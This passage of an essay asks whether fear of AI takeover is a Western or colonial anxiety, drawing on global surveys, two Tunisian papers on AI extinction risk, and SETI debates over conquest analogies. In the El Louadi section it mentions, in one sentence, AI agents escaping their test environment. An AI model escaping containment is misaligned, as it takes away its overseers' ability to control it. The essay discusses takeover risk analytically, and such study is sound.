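Surveys that cover more of the world have mostly asked about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on a spring 2025 survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico, and several thousand more in the United States. In the median country, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll*, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* lists the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil as the most concerned countries. A year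 later, Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reported on a Pew survey of 37 countries, in which concern was especially widespread in high-income ones.

GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a separate Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which found a similar pattern. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI, and people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. Losing control of advanced AI was one of the main fears across the countries surveyed.

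So far this gives some support to the critics, although high-income countries also include Japan and South Korea. The picture changes when people rate the danger itself. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Gen Z, people born between about 1997 and 2012, who call the dangers of AI "very serious." The United States and India tied for the highest figure, at 40 percent. The results allow some comparisons between former colonial powers and countries they once ruled:

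| Former colonial power | "Very serious" | Countries it once ruled | "Very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20% | Colombia, Peru | 29%, 28% |
| Portugal | 20% | Brazil | 23% |
| France | 18% | Morocco, Vietnam | 20%, 19% |

In these cases, young people in the former colony were at least as worried as those in the country that had ruled it. The gaps for France and Portugal are too small to mean much, but the gap between Spain and its two former colonies is eight or nine points. Worry was low in Sweden (18 percent), the Netherlands (16 percent) and Italy (13 percent), all Western countries. The survey covers only young people, and respondents could have taken "dangers" to mean fraud or unemployment as easily as extinction. Even so, anyone who attributes fear of AI to white or Western anxiety has to explain why young Peruvians are more worried than young Spaniards.

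India is among the most positive countries about AI in one survey and among the most worried in another. People can hope for much from a technology and still consider it dangerous. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, described in Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*, 45 percent of people in India's big cities called AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36 percent of Australians and 28 percent of Singaporeans. City dwellers may not be typical of the country. In Pew's 2025 survey, as Futurism reports, only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France.

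Some of the difference between rich and poor countries may therefore reflect how much people have heard about AI. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, India had the sharpest rise in nervousness about AI of any country surveyed, up 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. That would make sense if worry spreads with knowledge of AI. Japan doesn't fit this pattern, because about half of its adults have heard a lot about AI, yet only 12 percent of its young people call the dangers very serious.

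*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024), a literature review, seems to support the critics. It lists existential risk among Western worries, while African concerns center on inequality, dependence on Western technology and "data colonialism," the extraction of people's data by foreign companies. The review covers 150 studies from 2018 to 2023, and Frimpong searched only in English. It describes what scholars and institutions wrote about, which may differ from what people in Lagos or Nairobi fear.

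These surveys provide little evidence about Ali's third step, which concerns the people who write about apocalyptic AI, not the general public. Writers from a narrow group can spread a fear to people of every background. Nobody has shown that fear of AI *catastrophe* is mainly Western, but these surveys don't disprove it. The poll with the most direct question about the destruction of humanity did not cover Africa, Asia or Latin America.

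### Two papers from Tunis

Mohamed El Louadi teaches management at the University of Tunis in Tunisia, which France ruled until 1956. In autumn 2025 he wrote two papers about Yudkowsky and Soares's book and AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon surpasses human intelligence.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which El Louadi wrote with Emna Ben Romdhane of the University of Manouba, calls the beach parable's comparison with the Aztecs and the conquistadors striking but "inadequate." They object that it makes AI too much like a human enemy, not that it is Eurocentric or exploits an atrocity. Conquistadors fought the people they wanted to rule, whereas a vastly superior intelligence might give people no more attention than people give ants. If humans died out, it would be because a machine pursuing other goals treated them as negligible.

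El Louadi and Ben Romdhane try to put numbers on this. They write that an AI with an IQ of 200 would still be a competitor, but that humans would become invisible to one with an IQ of 1,000. Their objection, which is close to Yampolskiy's point about squirrels, does not depend on these figures. IQ ranks people against other people, and a score of 1,000 has no agreed meaning. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note that nobody has observed an AI improving itself in a runaway process, but they take the danger seriously and call the problem of giving AI the right goals the cornerstone of the debate about survival.

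The second paper, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), is far more skeptical. He divides the case for extinction into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal goals. He argues that nobody had observed any of these by November 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion. Human researchers had made every major breakthrough, and progress had followed smooth curves with no sudden acceleration. He contrasts these speculative risks with ones he considers observable, such as job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

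He then argues that talk of extinction is an ideological distraction that benefits those companies. He says it diverts public money and attention, lets the companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe, and persuades the public to accept present harms in order to avoid a future apocalypse. He takes much of this from two American critics of the technology industry, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, and does not draw on colonial history.

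Some of El Louadi's evidence is weak. He sees a sign of diminishing returns in the yearly gains on a well-known test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. But scores on such a test cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. His data also end before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. That escape makes it harder to dismiss misbehaving AI systems as mere speculation, though it is not runaway self-improvement. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

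Anyone who quotes his second paper as the formerly colonized world's judgment on AI extinction would have to leave out the paper he wrote with Ben Romdhane a month earlier.

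## The same dispute about contact with extraterrestrials

Scholars of colonialism, some of them Indigenous, have also objected at length to comparisons with colonial conquest in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). SETI astronomers look for radio or laser signals from other worlds. Like people who worry about AI takeover, they have to think about an encounter that has never happened, and they have often drawn on the examples of Columbus, Cortés and Captain Cook.

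### Hawking and the case for keeping quiet

In a television documentary in April 2010, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans." He thought trying to communicate with aliens was "too risky," as Heussner (2010) reported in *Stephen Hawking* for ABC News. He said people had only to look at themselves to see how intelligent life might turn into something they wouldn't want to meet. National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018) records that he imagined advanced aliens as nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonize, and that he repeated the Columbus comparison in 2016.

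Hawking's remark bears on a dispute about whether people should send signals into space. Most researchers only listen. But in 1974, the American astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward a distant star cluster. NASA later beamed music at the star Polaris, and History News Network presented Hawking's warning alongside that broadcast. Opponents fear that such messages could tell hostile aliens where to find us. Splice Today's *Sending Extraterrestrials a Message* notes that the size of this risk is debatable, given the distances. The signal to Polaris will take 430 years to arrive, so nobody there could receive it and reach Earth less than 860 years after it was sent.

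The comparison with Columbus supports staying silent only if aliens can travel to Earth. In his preface to *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013), editor Douglas Vakoch reports that SETI scientists have looked for other analogies because exchanging radio signals is so unlike the arrival of a European expedition.

### Denning on analogies that cannot be checked

Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist and archaeologist at York University in Toronto, is much more critical in her chapter of Vakoch's book. She writes that casting the Aztecs as humanity and Cortés as the alien is "neither particularly useful, nor innocent."

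Her doubts about usefulness come from comparing astrobiology with archaeology. Astrobiologists study deserts on Earth to prepare for exploring Mars, and they can later find their mistakes by sending a spacecraft. Archaeologists use the behavior of living people to interpret ancient sites, but they can rarely check their interpretations because most ancient behavior left no trace. Nobody knows whether alien intelligence is hard to reach, like Mars, or not there to be found.

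Denning adds to the earlier debates about trivialization by explaining how such comparisons can harm living people even if they don't make light of anyone's suffering. When archaeologists use present-day African foragers to explain a European site from 30,000 years ago, the foragers start to look like leftovers from the Stone Age. Governments have forcibly resettled and "modernized" such groups on much the same reasoning.

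Denning also thinks that most people who use these analogies know the history poorly, partly because scholars long neglected it. Archaeological atlases from the 1970s and 1980s devoted at least half their coverage to Europe and the Near East, and 13.5 percent to the Americas. But she oversimplifies the conquest herself when she attributes the Old World's victory "categorically" to epidemics, a view that neither Townsend nor Thornton shares.

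She proposes a few questions for anyone tempted by an analogy:

- How well do we know the case we are borrowing?
- Is it likely to resemble the unknown case closely enough to help?
- Will the comparison teach us anything more about the borrowed case, or will it do damage there?

She would mostly give up trying to predict the outcome of contact with aliens, which she likens to the ancient practice of reading the future in animal entrails. She wants policymakers to start by admitting that nobody knows the risks. Scholars who study society could then work on present problems, such as protecting the search for life as more governments and companies gain access to space.

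SETI researchers had already expressed some of these doubts, as Denning acknowledges. A 1999 study by John Billingham and colleagues treated historical analogies as prompts for thought rather than reliable guides. Michael Michaud observed in 2007 that optimists and pessimists about contact each choose the cases that suit them. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley suggested a less dramatic precedent, modern scholars' long struggle to decipher Maya inscriptions. This seems a better comparison for receiving a radio message, though it would be little use for thinking about extraterrestrials arriving in ships.

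### The Working Group's answer

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search for alien signals, asked four scholars what SETI scientists should know about possible contact. Two are Indigenous: Sonya Atalay, an Anishinaabe archaeologist, and Kim TallBear, a professor of Native studies and citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate. The other two are the anthropologist William Lempert and David Delgado Shorter, who studies Indigenous cultures. They later published their reply unedited as *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues, 2021).

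They objected to the phrase "advanced civilizations" in the project's description of itself. In their view, the expectation that an advanced civilization will meet a less advanced one comes largely from the colonization of the Americas. They argued that a society can be very good at sending signals across space without being good at anything else, and that there is no objective way to rank whole societies. They also objected to calling a civilization "intelligent," because this applies a measure designed for individuals to a group.

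The four scholars still treated colonial history as a guide. They called the record of contact on Earth troubling, and they asked SETI to distinguish itself from the conquistadors, missionaries and slave raiders who had sought contact before. But while Hawking had compared humanity to the Native Americans, Atalay and colleagues compared the scientists to the explorers and worried for the beings they might find.

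In his own comments, Lempert added that violent aliens in Western films are a projection of "a violent colonial disposition" onto others. Hawking might have agreed, since he told people to look at themselves. But Hawking concluded that humans should avoid attention, while Lempert asked whether Western countries with a record of colonial violence should be seeking contact at all.

The group's one recommendation was a public statement of research ethics explaining why the scientists want contact, who would benefit, and how they know their methods will cause no harm. The statement would also recognize that all life has a right to refuse contact, and would make the people who seek contact responsible for protecting those they find. Earlier proposals covered what to do after a detection. The group wanted principles in place while scientists were still listening because, as Shorter put it, contact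 is a long phase that begins when one side starts watching the other.

Some of this is easy, since anyone can state their purposes. But Shorter also asked for a literal demonstration that a signal is harmless, which is impossible when the recipients are beings of an entirely unknown kind. Taken strictly, his standard would rule out every message. That may be reasonable, but it demands much more than publishing a page on a website.

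The meeting went badly, according to Shorter and TallBear (2021), in *An Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact*. Some listeners rolled their eyes or talked among themselves, and most stared at their phones. Then the video link failed in one direction, and the three scholars speaking remotely thought they were alone. Lempert, who was in the room, asked the organizers to cut the feed or at least mute it, but they left it on and listened. Several people who attended later apologized by email. Shorter and TallBear write that the group's recommendations went largely unheard. Their account and TallBear's similar one in Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022) both give the speakers' side.

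Shorter and TallBear see the episode as an answer to a defense they often hear from SETI researchers, that "only listening" can do no harm. The episode shows that listening can wrong someone, but it is less clear that picking up a radio signal from a distant planet would wrong the senders in the same way, especially if they meant others to hear it.

### Columbus Day, 1992

Listening can also affect people on Earth. In *Imaginative Cosmos*, the historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau (2021) points out that radio telescopes need remote places with little interference, and that such land often has a colonial history. Green Bank in West Virginia, where Drake ran the first modern search in 1960, stands on former Iroquois hunting grounds. A British treaty of 1758 had closed these grounds to settlers, but the new United States disregarded it.

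NASA began its first search for alien signals on October 12, 1992, the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's landing, and used Columbus in its publicity. Drake had once defended funding for the search by saying that Columbus had no evidence of the New World when he left Spain. On the day the search began, Apache protesters gathered at the University of Arizona, which was helping to build an observatory on Mount Graham, a mountain sacred to them. The observatory was not part of NASA's search, but its builders had also planned to name a telescope after Columbus. In 1997, after the arrest of an Apache man who had climbed the mountain to pray for his daughter, the university began requiring Native Americans to apply in writing at least two business days before praying there.

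Charbonneau mainly criticizes SETI scientists for mistaking the history they knew for the way any civilization must develop. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, for example, ranked civilizations by whether they controlled energy on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. She grants that he did not say conquest was good. His scale is also useful, because a more powerful transmitter is easier to detect, whoever built it. The scale becomes doubtful when people treat it as a sequence that every society follows.

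She wants astronomers to work with scholars of the humanities and people from other cultures, and to consider local communities when choosing telescope sites, rather than abandon the search. An earlier attempt at such cooperation had mixed results. In 1971 the astronomer Carl Sagan invited the historian William McNeill to an American-Soviet conference, and McNeill left unimpressed by the scientists' confidence that history follows a predictable path. Kardashev called humanities scholars "windbags."

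Sagan also objected to the Columbus theme at NASA's 1992 ceremony, reminding the audience that people already lived in America when Columbus arrived. Charbonneau reports that, more recently, some astronomers have tried to combine Indigenous perspectives with their own, and that some prominent ones have called for moving the Thirty Meter Telescope away from Mauna Kea in Hawaii. In 2023 a member of an ethics and astrobiology group held a public conversation with Shorter, which UCHRI published as *On Astrobiology, Ontology, and Decoloniality*. These steps show interest, but they are much less than the ethics statement the Working Group had asked for.

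### The only evidence there is

The best defense of contact analogies is that we have no other experience to draw on. The psychologist Albert Harrison, whom Denning quotes, called historical precedents "our only experiential basis right now," though he advised treating them with some skepticism. The astrophysicist Michael Hart also reasoned from human history when he argued in 1975 that humanity is probably alone. He wrote that humans had colonized every part of the globe they could. If alien civilizations existed, he argued, at least one should therefore have colonized the galaxy by now, but there was no sign of one.

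Charbonneau answers that only some human cultures built colonial empires, so their behavior cannot represent that of intelligent life in general. She cites a paper suggesting that alien civilizations may live sustainably and stay close to home. Her objection corrects Hart's account of humanity but does not quite defeat his argument, which requires only one expanding civilization, however many others stay home. His critics need a reason why expansion would fail wherever a civilization tried it, such as a shortage of resources.

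Lempert (2021), in *From Interstellar Imperialism to Celestial Wayfinding*, gives a good example of how much depended on particular institutions. In 1768 James Cook sailed for Tahiti to observe Venus crossing the face of the sun, so that astronomers could calculate the sun's distance from Earth. The president of the Royal Society, which had proposed the voyage, had forbidden Cook to claim land. But Cook also carried a sealed letter from the king ordering him to go on in search of a southern continent and annex as much as he could. Cook worried about bringing disease to Tahiti, but Lempert argues that such scruples count for little when an empire runs the expedition.

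The colonization of Australia therefore shows what an eighteenth-century monarchy did with a navy and a desire for territory. Aliens might have neither. The precedent shows that a meeting between unequal societies can end in dispossession, which is enough to justify some caution, but it doesn't prove Hawking's claim that a visit by aliens would end that way.

### Which points carry over to AI

Denning, Charbonneau and the Working Group were writing about extraterrestrials, so applying their arguments to AI takeover is an inference. Several of them seem to carry over:

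- Denning's questions about the borrowed case apply to any conquest analogy. Kokotajlo's reliance on Wikipedia in his original essay is close to what she warns against.
- An AI could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so calling it "more advanced" does not explain how it would take control.
- A few astronomers can send a message on behalf of a planet that never agreed to it, and a few companies can build systems that might endanger everyone. The demand that such people state their purposes and accept responsibility for the results fits AI developers well.
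- Cook's sealed orders are a reason to ask what an AI company's investors and government want, however careful its scientists are.
- Hart's reasoning also has a counterpart, since most AI systems could be harmless and one could still attempt a takeover. The others might help to stop it, though, which distant civilizations could not easily do.

Other points do not carry over, or do so only weakly:

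- Denning's advice to stop predicting is less persuasive for AI. Nobody can examine an alien, but people can test AI systems.
- SETI scientists can say that radio contact across light-years is nothing like an invasion. AI systems already run on computers that people depend on, so distance offers no such reassurance.
- Denning's claim about epidemics would make the conquest a poor precedent for AI, which carries no smallpox, but the claim is too simple.
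- Lempert's complaint about projection has less force, because aliens would owe nothing to human history, whereas AI systems learn from human writing and work for human institutions. Looking at ourselves, as Hawking advised, may tell us more about AI than about anyone living near Polaris.
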